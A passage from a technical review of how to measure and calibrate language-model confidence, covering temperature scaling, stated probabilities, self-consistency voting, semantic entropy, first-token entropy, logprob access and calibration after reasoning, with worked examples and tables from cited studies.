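Reward training adds the reward difference divided by β to the gap between two answers' logits. Temperature scaling divides every gap by the same number, which can't reverse additions of different sizes, so a temperature that is right for close questions makes the model underconfident on easy ones. Temperature scaling fails completely if training changed which answer is more probable. If raters had preferred "tails", with the rewards swapped, "heads" would have fallen to 17%, and a higher temperature could bring it close to 50% but not above it.

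Temperature scaling often reduces miscalibration a lot but doesn't eliminate it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. This lowered the average ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.098, still well above what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for most base models. A temperature may also work only for the kind of question used to fit it. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found temperature scaling effective for two earlier models on data like their training data, but used a different method for unfamiliar data.

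Luo and colleagues' own method needs no answer key. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which the two models pick the same answer. On other questions, the base model's confidence is about a different answer. If the base model gives A 30% and B 70%, and the post-trained model gives A 90%, no temperature can reproduce the base model's split. The closest match is 50–50, which requires an infinite temperature, so a few such questions can make the chosen temperature far too high for the rest.

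This method lowered Gemma's ECE to 0.086. It also worked when the two models came from different companies. Matching GPT-4o to the base version of Gemma 3 12B on medical questions lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

The method needs no answer key, so researchers could also apply it to opinion questions. It would only give the post-trained model's answers roughly the same spread as the base model's. That spread comes from what people tend to write, so it wouldn't show how strongly either model holds an opinion.

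### Is the overconfident model making a mistake?

Wagner and Abend argue that it isn't. As their coin illustrates, matching how often each outcome occurs (*distribution estimation*) and giving the single best answer (*response prediction*) call for different outputs. Rewards apply to individual replies, so they train a model for response prediction. On this view, researchers who complain that its probabilities are overconfident make a category error, because they should not have expected the two distributions to match.

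The same argument applies to pre-training alone. Suppose the text contained a thousand sensible forecasters, each asked to call the next toss of this coin, which lands heads 60% of the time. All of them would write "heads", so a base model that predicted the text perfectly would give "heads" a probability of 100%. The model's probability would match the coin's bias only if the forecasters estimated the bias correctly and then called heads at random 60% of the time, which would make them right less often than always calling heads.

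Wagner and Abend apply the same criticism to Kadavath and colleagues and others who treat output probabilities as confidence. I think this goes too far for base models on exam questions. The text after an exam question often comes from someone who had the answer key. If a model can't tell whether the key has B or C, its best prediction is to give each a probability that matches how often it turns out to be right, so estimating the text is the same as estimating the truth. Wagner and Abend accept that the two match when writers know the outcome and report it faithfully. That would explain why base models can be well calibrated on exams and still give bad probabilities for coins and bananas.

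Their case is much stronger for post-trained models. Even there, a probability that isn't a degree of belief can carry information about one. In the table above, the questions that started at 60%, 90% and 99% stay in the same order after reward training, which fits the earlier finding that models with high ECE can separate right from wrong answers well. But with a very small β, all three probabilities would be so close to 100% that the differences would be hard to use.

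### Asking the model to state a probability

As a remedy, Wagner and Abend propose having the model write the probability as its answer, which they call second-order prediction. The conference listing of their paper, *Position* (2026), describes this as the only theoretically sound method, but the paper does not rule out using a separately trained probability estimator.

The advantage is that a model trained to give the best answer can now give the right number. Suppose it states a probability q for heads and pays a penalty equal to the squared error, (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. The expected penalty is

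0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q²

This is 0.40 at q = 1 and 0.34 at q = 0.92, and it reaches its minimum of 0.24 at q = 0.6. Reward training can then concentrate the model's probability on one output without harm, because that output is "60%".

Current models are often bad at this, as Wagner and Abend admit. They cite evidence that post-trained models' stated probabilities are better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results are less favourable to stated probabilities. They presented each of the four options to the model as its own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. For post-trained models with the chat template, the stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61. When they instead asked whether the answer was true, the probability of "true" had an average ECE of 0.29.

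Three of every four answers shown were wrong, which made this a harsh test. A model that always wrote "90%" would have an ECE of 0.65, so 0.61 suggests that the models gave high confidence to nearly any answer presented as their own. When the same answers appeared in the user's message instead, the stated percentages fell by 18 points on average. Changing the speaker provides no evidence about the answer, so at least one of the two percentages can't be a good measure of what the model believes. Stated numbers can also be too coarse, as with the Qwen model that wrote "70" for almost every passage, and the numbers for competing answers need not add up to 100%.

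Wagner and Abend reply that these are weaknesses of current models, not of the objective, and that further training can correct them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* offers some support, with a method that rewards a model for both a correct answer and a well-calibrated statement of confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which rewards encourage both, and warns that training for calibration alone may reduce accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models start out using only a few confidence values, so reinforcement learning rarely tries the others. Teaching the models a wider range of values before reinforcement learning, based on their own sampled answers, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

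All of these rewards require checking whether the answer was right. An opinion question about the retirement age has no right answer to check against, so a model's "80% in favour" can only reflect how it learned to assign probabilities on questions that have one.

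## Averaging over sampled reasoning paths, and what it costs

Researchers can let the model reason to the end many times and count its final answers, instead of relying on an immediate answer or a percentage that the model writes down. This method is called self-consistency. Each answer's share of the total estimates its probability averaged over the model's possible reasoning paths.

### From many replies to one probability

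The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the same question n times and sample a new reasoning path each time.
2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning.
3. Merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "0.5" and "1/2".
4. Divide the number of votes for each answer by n.

In symbols, the share of answer a is

p̂(a) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

where a_i is the final answer of path i, and the bracket is 1 if that answer is a and 0 if it isn't. Because likelier paths turn up more often in the sample, a reply ends in a with exactly the path-averaged probability. The share is therefore right on average, however few paths the researcher samples. Strictly, this requires sampling at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens. Many studies use a lower temperature or drop unlikely tokens, and their votes then estimate the average for a somewhat different distribution.

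Suppose a model's reasoning on a two-option question comes in three kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of path | How often the model writes it | Chance that it ends in A | Contribution to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up an equation | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Tries a few examples | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Misreads the question | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The probability of A, averaged over the sampled reasoning paths, is 65%. If the same model had to answer without reasoning first, it might give A a probability of 30%, and an evaluator reading the first token would record B.

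*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* used 40 paths per question. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with a single path built from the likeliest token at each step, and 74.4% with a vote. The paper also tested PaLM on tasks where written reasoning doesn't always help:

| Test | Immediate answer | One path | Vote over paths |
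| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI R1 (does one text imply another?) | 69.1% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| e-SNLI (the same task, easier texts) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE (the same task) | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 71.3% | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| HotpotQA (questions combining several facts) | 27.1% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On three of the five tests, a single reasoning path did worse than no reasoning, but the vote across paths did best on all five. A single path is only one draw from the distribution, so it is a poor guide to what the model tends to conclude.

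One question was whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States. The single path began with the claim that it is and ended with the answer yes. Two sampled paths had Albany, New York as the most populous and ended with the answer no, although their population figures were slightly off. The vote counts only final answers, so a path with a small mistake can still contribute a correct vote.

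Likely paths already turn up more often in the sample, so giving them more weight counts their probability twice. In the paper, weighting each path by its raw probability lowered PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 59.9%.

### Answers in different words

Merging is easy for letters and numbers but harder for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built on a method from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). They put two replies in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, with a language model as the judge. They then calculated the entropy of the groups,

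SE = −Σ_c P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. If ten replies split 6–4, this semantic entropy is 0.67. If they split 6–1–1–1–1, it is 1.23. The leading answer has 60% in both cases, but the entropy also reflects how scattered the other replies are.

With ten replies per question, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.790, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy calculated over exact wordings scored 0.691. Counting the replies in each group worked about as well as using their token probabilities, so the method doesn't need logprobs. But the replies were single sentences without written reasoning, so the result applies to the spread of immediate answers.

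The judge can also group replies badly. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, some replies gave 1 October 1998 and another gave just 1998. The judge separated them, and the method flagged a correct answer as probably made up. On an opinion question, it would be even less clear whether "raise the retirement age" and "raise it gradually" are one answer or two, and the reported probability would depend on how the judge grouped them.

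### How precise ten votes are

Each vote in the worked example independently has a 65% chance of going to A. The standard error of A's share of the votes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.15 for 10 paths and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many paths. With 10 paths, B would beat A about 9% of the time, and they would tie another 15% of the time.

Real votes are noisy too. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) added 16 more samples for each of 201 selected questions on which a model had already voted 16 times. The leading answer changed on 33 of the questions. When the vote was close, the extra samples had the most chances to correct a wrong answer, but also to overturn a right one.

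If logprobs are available, researchers can do better than counting votes. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the model's probabilities for all the options at the end of each path. One path by Llama-3.2-3B gave the four options probabilities of 26%, 43%, 21% and 10%. A vote would keep only one letter drawn from these probabilities. Averaging the probabilities across paths uses all four and has the same expected result.

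The benefit follows from splitting the variance of a single vote. If θ is the probability of A at the end of a path, then

p(1 − p) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

In the example, the variance of a single sampled answer is 0.2275, of which 0.0925 comes from differences between paths and 0.135 from the random draw of a letter at the end. Reading the letter probabilities instead of drawing a letter removes the 0.135, which cuts the standard error for 10 paths from 0.15 to about 0.10. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 would take 37 paths instead of 91.

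Using answer probabilities instead of only counting votes helps little if most paths end with nearly all the probability on one answer. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues report needing 46.4–95.6% fewer paths, but that was in a test where they flattened Qwen3-1.7B's answer probabilities with temperatures between 4 and 32. At the normal temperature, they allowed up to 128 paths and required 95% confidence in the leading answer. Their method then succeeded in 90.8% of runs with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 89.3% for a method that only counts votes. The difference was much larger with Llama-3.2-1B, at 56.6% compared with 37.5%.

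### What more paths cannot fix

Sampling error is only part of the problem. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the expected squared error of a vote share into two terms:

E[(p̂ − y)²] = p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Only the sampling term depends on n. If A is correct in the worked example, the other term is 0.35², or 0.1225. Going from 10 paths to 100 lowers the total from 0.145 to 0.125, but no number of paths can bring it below 0.1225. If A is wrong, the other term is 0.65², or 0.4225, and more paths only make the evaluator more certain that the model favours a wrong answer.

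Farquhar and colleagues therefore distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed. Sampling exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception from the training text that appears in nearly every path, or a false reply that training rewarded.

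The average also doesn't measure what the model believed before it reasoned. In the worked example, the 65% isn't a more accurate measurement of the state that produced the immediate 30%, because the model reasoned further on each path.

Even as a measure of what the model would conclude, the average can hide an important difference. Imagine one model that ends every path at 65% for A, and another that ends 65% of its paths certain of A and the rest certain of B. Both would give A about 65 votes in 100. The former is consistently unsure. The latter is never unsure when it answers, and which answer it is sure of depends on chance, so it would be odd to call 65% its degree of belief. (Huang and colleagues use these two cases as the extremes in their proofs, because reading the probabilities helps most in the former and not at all in the latter.)

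This is a particular problem for surveys, because averaging would make a model look moderate even if each reasoning path argued with full confidence for whichever side it happened to start on. Reporting each path's probabilities alongside the average would reveal the difference.

### When the first token is enough

The best evidence for the cheap method comes from Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*. They tested three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of short factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with 1,000 questions from each. The models answered directly, without reasoning. Gabriel and Wang skipped punctuation and openers such as "Answer:", found the first token with real content, and calculated the entropy H of its 100 most likely values. Their confidence score is

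φ = 1 − H / ln 100

φ is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. An even split between two tokens still scores 0.85, so φ can rank answers by confidence but isn't a probability of being right.

φ had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement, which is the share of ten sampled replies that mean the same as the model's main answer. The p-value in the table is the share of 1,000 resampled sets of questions on which φ did not have the higher AUROC.

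| Questions | Model | First token | Semantic agreement | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | < 0.001 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.014 |

The first token scored higher than semantic agreement in all six comparisons, but the difference was significant in only three, and a standard correction for running six tests would leave two. Without Mistral on PopQA, the average lead would fall from about 0.026 to 0.018. Gabriel and Wang therefore claim only that their method matches semantic agreement. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by only 0.021 over φ alone, so the ten extra replies added little.

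This makes sense for questions that the model answers without reasoning first. For those questions, sampling ten replies is a noisy way to estimate probabilities that the model already provides. Ten replies can produce only 11 different scores, from 0/10 to 10/10, which leaves many ties. Gabriel and Wang also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so their samples can miss some of the alternatives that φ detects.

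For the same reason, the result doesn't carry over to questions that need working out, such as the Mozart question. Gabriel and Wang limit their claim to short factual questions in English and warn that φ will miss falsehoods the model is confident about. They didn't test larger models or compare φ with the probability of the whole answer. On TriviaQA, they found that φ was slightly lower for longer answers from Llama and Mistral, even after controlling for correctness.

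### Tokens, calls and waiting time

Gabriel and Wang's method costs about one eleventh as much as semantic agreement, because it needs one reply instead of eleven. That leaves out the cost of judging which replies mean the same. The difference is far larger when the alternative is to sample full reasoning paths. If each path has 1,000 tokens, the worked example would cost:

| Method | Calls | Tokens written | Standard error |
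| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probability | 1 | 1 | none, but it measures the immediate answer |
| 10 paths, counting votes | 10 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 10 paths, averaging their probabilities | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 100 paths, counting votes | 100 | 100,000 | 0.05 |

For strong models on easy tests, extra paths hardly improve accuracy. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 98% with one path to 99.2% with 3 and 99.6% with 15. Twenty paths raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. Loo measured only accuracy and cost. Even if the vote almost never changes the answer, a split vote might identify the few answers worth checking.

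Researchers can save tokens by stopping once one answer is clearly winning. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) checked for this after every path. If the leading answer had v₁ votes and the runner-up had v₂, they modeled the leader's underlying share of votes between the two with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. They stopped once this share had more than a 95% probability of being above one half. If every vote agrees, that probability is 1 − (1/2)^(v₁ + 1), which is 93.8% after three votes and 96.9% after four, so sampling stops at four. If one of the first four paths disagrees and the rest agree, sampling stops at six votes to one.

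Compared with a fixed number of paths, usually 40, this took 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 10 paths on average and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. Harder questions produce more split votes, so they offer smaller savings. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, measured this against a fixed 16 paths. These are their results for Llama-3.2-3B:

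| Test | Accuracy, 16 paths | Computation saved, Aggarwal's rule | Computation saved, Kim's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 83.9% | 49.0% | 58.7% |
| MATH-500 | 54.8% | 20.4% | 33.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.4% | 17.5% | 23.4% |
| Omni-MATH (harder maths) | 16.1% | 7.0% | 22.4% |

Kim and colleagues' rule accepts the first answer if the model is confident enough in even the least certain parts of its reasoning. Otherwise, it samples more paths and gives more weight to those in which the model is more confident. The additional reduction in computation came with a 1.4-point drop in accuracy on MATH-500.

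Other methods vary widely in how much sampling they save. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 on five reasoning tests and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote's accuracy. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) saved only 14% to 30% of samples on GSM8K. *Concise-9B* (2026) uses short readouts from the first path, about 48 tokens each, to decide whether to sample another. It stopped after the first path on 82.7% of problems. In total it solved 1,979 problems, using two thirds of the tokens of a rule that begins with two paths and solved 1,984.

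Stopping partway through a path is much riskier. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that ends the reasoning once several forced answers in a row agree. The rule saved 77–90% of the tokens but lost 56–70 points of accuracy. The alternating sum, where the forced answer stayed at 50, shows how this can happen.

All of these rules are designed to find the leading answer, and stopping early can badly distort the estimate of its probability. In the worked example, there is an 18% chance that the first four paths all end in A. Aggarwal and colleagues' rule would then end sampling with A's share at 100%, although the true figure is 65%. Researchers who want to use the share as a measure of confidence should fix the number of paths in advance.

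Saving tokens can also take longer. If 16 paths run in parallel, the vote is ready when the longest one finishes, but a rule that checks the votes after every path has to run them one after another. Small batches are a good compromise. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, a rule that samples four paths at a time saved 44.6% of the computation on GSM8K, nearly as much as the 49.0% saved by sampling one at a time. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses the results and duration of the first batch to decide whether to run a second and how large to make it. It was designed to choose the reply with the best reward score rather than to count votes.

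Another option is to do the sampling once, during training. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, sampled 20 answers to each of about 560,000 factual questions and trained small add-ons to predict the vote share from the question alone. They then corrected the predictions using 1,000 questions whose answers had been marked right or wrong, which gave about 98% of the performance they got from marking all of them. The model can then give a confidence score before it writes anything. Predicting the vote share should be easier for factual questions than for long calculations, where Nakkiran and colleagues' add-ons often failed to predict which answer the model would reach.

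### Which interfaces return logprobs

Counting votes requires only the text of the replies, so it works with any model. First-token probabilities and the answer probabilities at the end of each path require logprobs, which OpenAI has mostly restricted to models that don't reason. A developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* got the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. For reasoning models, developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report an error that logprobs are not supported. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

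GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have been a partial exception. In January 2026, the developer who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get logprobs from both models by turning reasoning off, but not while also forcing the reply into a fixed format. OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. These reports don't cover the GPT-6 models, so researchers should send a test request before planning a study around logprobs. Google's interfaces have had gaps too. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash through the interface that imitates OpenAI's.

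With GPT-5.1, a researcher can get the probabilities of an immediate answer, or let the model use its built-in reasoning and count how often it gives each answer, but can't get the answer probabilities at the end of that reasoning. Gabriel and Wang's score is also only approximate when an interface returns probabilities for 20 tokens instead of 100. Models with public weights have neither restriction.

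## Calibration of confidence after reasoning

With an open-weight model, a researcher can let the reasoning finish and then read the probability of the answer token. This probability is usually close to 100%, even when the answer is wrong.

### Copying an answer that is already in the text

Suppose the reasoning about Australia ends with "so the capital is Canberra, which is option C". Nearly any language model would then give C a probability of about 99%, whether or not it had any information about Australia, because the answer is already in the text. If the reasoning had ended with "Sydney, which is option A", A would have got the same 99%. In the earlier notation, this number is p(a | q, z) for a path z that already contains a. Most of the model's uncertainty is now in which path it writes, and that can't be measured from a single path. In the first Canberra example, the path-averaged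 probability was 80%, but a researcher who sampled one path would have seen either 99% or 5%.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They had planned to measure the calibration of both token probabilities and the confidence that models state as a number. But their prompts also told the models to reason first, and once the reasoning mentioned an answer, the probability of the final letter was heavily biased towards that answer. They published the comparison in an appendix with a warning. For GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, the token probabilities tended to be higher than the stated numbers and were usually slightly worse calibrated.

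In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models three sets of maths word problems and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each final answer. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B got 4.2%, 19.0% and 2.8% of the problems wrong. Its expected calibration errors (ECEs) were equal to these error rates, at 0.042, 0.190 and 0.028, so it gave nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability of about 100%.

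In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested whether naming the answer is the cause. They used models that answer questions about images, and measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. They took 3,900 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning contained its final answer, replaced every mention of that answer in the reasoning with a mask, and read the answer's probability again.

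| Text before the answer | PRR of the answer's probability |
| --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with as many random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer restored most of the calibration lost through reasoning, while masking random tokens did not. The last three rows cover the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the result. The test was harder to interpret on maths problems, where masking random tokens also did a lot of damage, perhaps by breaking up the calculation.

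### The chance of solving it and the chance of having solved it

Reasoning also changes what a confidence score should measure. *CALIBER* separates two estimates. Before reasoning, the model can estimate its chance of solving the question, averaged over all the reasoning paths it might write. Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that its particular answer is right, given the path that led to it. If a model solves a problem seven times in ten, the right estimate before reasoning is 70%. Afterwards, the right estimate might be 10% if the path contains an obvious error and 95% if it contains no apparent errors.

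The method trains a model to write both numbers, one before its reasoning and one after its answer. For each question, the model writes N replies, and reply i earns

R_i = c_i + f_i + [1 − (b_i − c̄)²] + [1 − (d_i − c_i)²]

Here c_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, f_i is 1 if the reply has the required format, b_i and d_i are the confidence before and after, and c̄ is the share of the N replies that are right. If seven of ten replies are right, the target for b_i is 70% in all ten, while the target for d_i is 100% in the seven right replies and 0% in the three wrong ones.

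Training everything at once failed because the confidence number given beforehand soon collapsed to a few values. The algorithm compares replies to the same question, so it learns little from a reward that hardly differs between them, and this number has the same target in every reply. The researchers therefore trained only this number and the format for the first 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and the first 100 in a 30-billion-parameter one.

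The table compares the result with two other kinds of training. The accuracy, AUROC and first ECE are for maths questions like those used in training. GPQA tests whether the calibration carries over to other subjects.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, right answers only | 78.9% | 0.502 | 0.211 | 0.609 |
| 7B, right answers and confidence afterwards | 78.6% | 0.753 | 0.092 | 0.149 |
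| 7B, *CALIBER* | 78.0% | 0.806 | 0.028 | 0.093 |
| 30B, right answers only | 83.3% | 0.528 | 0.162 | 0.400 |
| 30B, right answers and confidence afterwards | 82.6% | 0.807 | 0.029 | 0.130 |
| 30B, *CALIBER* | 81.7% | 0.797 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

When training rewarded only correct answers, the 7B model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was at chance, so it must have stated about 100% nearly every time. Stated confidence can therefore saturate too, and training can largely fix that. But *CALIBER* still had an ECE of 0.296 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the 7B model got right only 5% of the time. The maths figures also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

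All these scores are for the number stated *after* reasoning, so they don't measure the calibration of the earlier number. On unfamiliar questions, the 7B model raised its confidence from the first number to the second by an average of 5.0 points when it was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are in the right direction but small. The model may be partly copying the earlier number, which is already in the text.

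The researchers swapped the targets to test whether matching them matters. The swap slightly improved the 7B model's ECE on maths, from 0.028 to 0.024. It worsened ECE on the three unfamiliar sets at both model sizes, most of all for the 30B model on GPQA, where ECE rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

The mathematics only partly explains this. As with the biased coin, a squared-error penalty is lowest when the stated number matches the true chance. Before reasoning, the swapped target therefore rewards the same number, but with more noise. After reasoning, the swap matters because the model scores best by stating 70% even when it can see a mistake. But 70% would still be calibrated, since the model gets such questions right 70% of the time. The model would only be worse at picking out its wrong answers. The argument therefore predicts a lower AUROC, which the swapped models did have on maths. It doesn't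 predict the large rise in ECE on unfamiliar questions.

### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can settle on a wrong idea early and then grow more confident as it writes more text that agrees with that idea. They predict that expected calibration error (ECE) first falls and then rises as the model reasons for longer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work.

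The ECE they report did almost the opposite. It was 0.044 with no reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, 0.050 with a step-by-step solution and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These figures can't be right, though, because the paper also reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 points with no reasoning and by 25 points with the most. ECE can never be smaller than that overall gap:

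Σ_m w_m |acc_m − conf_m| ≥ |acc − conf|

where w_m is the share of answers in bin m. Errors in opposite directions cancel out on the right but not on the left. The ECE should therefore have been at least 0.49 with no reasoning and about 0.25 with the most.

If the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy are correct, reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while stated confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. Even then, the evidence is weak because the researchers could score only 42% of the responses, and an unsure model may be more likely to give a reply they can't score. They tested a larger model only without reasoning.

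Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, also reports worsening calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school maths problems, ECE rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. The confidence score came from the average log-probability of the tokens in each step, not from the answer. At the first step every problem scored between 0.802 and 0.818, so the ECE mostly depends on how many problems the model got right. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and those probably belong to harder problems. Zhao describes the rise as steady, but reports a rank correlation of only 0.27 between step and ECE, when a steady rise would give 1.

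However, Yoon and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning can improve the calibration of stated confidence, according to Welch and colleagues. Michael and colleagues found something similar when they compared five reasoning models with six chat models. In one test, the models guessed the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. The reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

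Some of that advantage probably came from memorized data. An automated judge found clear signs of specific life-table values in 50–72% of the responses from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost no such signs in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, but their ECEs (0.040 and 0.063) were still lower than that of GPT-4o, the best chat model (0.085). The chat models were also prompted to reason briefly, so the test compared different kinds of model, not the same model with and without reasoning.

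Across all the models, stated confidence varied less than accuracy. For guesses within one year, average confidence was 34% and the true chance was 10%. For guesses within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It also appeared on logic questions from a law school admission test, where Claude Sonnet 4 was 71% confident and 45% accurate, while o3 was 82% confident and 97% accurate.

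This partly reconciles the findings. If reasoning raises accuracy a lot and stated confidence only a little, overconfidence shrinks even though the model is no better at judging its own answers. On questions where reasoning doesn't raise accuracy, the same small rise in confidence makes calibration worse.

### When agreement overtakes the answer token

Welch and colleagues compared several confidence scores with and without reasoning. The table shows the PRR of three of them for Qwen3-VL-8B: the probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of "yes" when the model is asked if its answer is correct, and the vote share among ten sampled replies. The last row for each test shows results for a version of the model trained to reason.

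| Test | Reasoning | Accuracy | Answer tokens | "Yes, correct" | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths with images | None | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 |
| Maths with images | Prompted | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| Maths with images | Trained | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.767 |
| Pet breeds | None | 79.3% | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.525 |
| Pet breeds | Prompted | 76.2% | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.264 |
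| Pet breeds | Trained | 77.2% | 0.120 | 0.538 | 0.223 |

Without reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens ranked answers better than agreement did on all four of the study's tests, much as Gabriel and Wang found for short factual questions. With reasoning, agreement ranked answers better on maths. The token probabilities became almost useless in the model trained to reason, while the score for agreement more than doubled, because agreement compares the answers that different reasoning paths reach and doesn't depend on how probable each answer is given its own path.

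Agreement between reasoning paths also became a much worse measure of confidence on pet breeds, though the paper calls this measure robust. Reasoning didn't help the model recognise breeds, and if the model misreads a photo the same way every time, ten paths will agree on the wrong breed.

PRR measures only ranking. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested calibration in up to 20 text models on seven sets of science and maths questions. They applied four methods to the same sampled replies, and only agreement among ten replies was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values in most models, though it improved somewhat in OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions.

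### Averaging along one path

Sampling ten paths takes a lot of compute, and Ma and colleagues found an alternative for maths that takes less. They averaged the probabilities of *all* the tokens in a reply, not just the answer's tokens. (This average is taken along one path, whereas the path-averaged probability averages one answer's probability over many paths.) The idea is that a wrong solution often contains some steps with low-probability tokens, even if its last line has high probability because it copies an earlier result.

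The whole-path average had a lower ECE than the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it lowered ECE from 0.166 to 0.053. On GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers, ECE was still 0.457, down from 0.622.

Luck may explain much of the low ECE. Qwen3-8B's whole-path ECE was 0.006 on GSM8K, 0.017 on SVAMP (another set of easy problems) and 0.144 on GSMHard, and its accuracy was 95.8%, 97.2% and 81.0% respectively. We would expect these results if the average token probability were about 95% on every test. That average would look very well calibrated wherever the model was right about 95% of the time. It isn't defined in terms of correctness, and it gives a predictable word such as "the" as much weight as the key step of a calculation.

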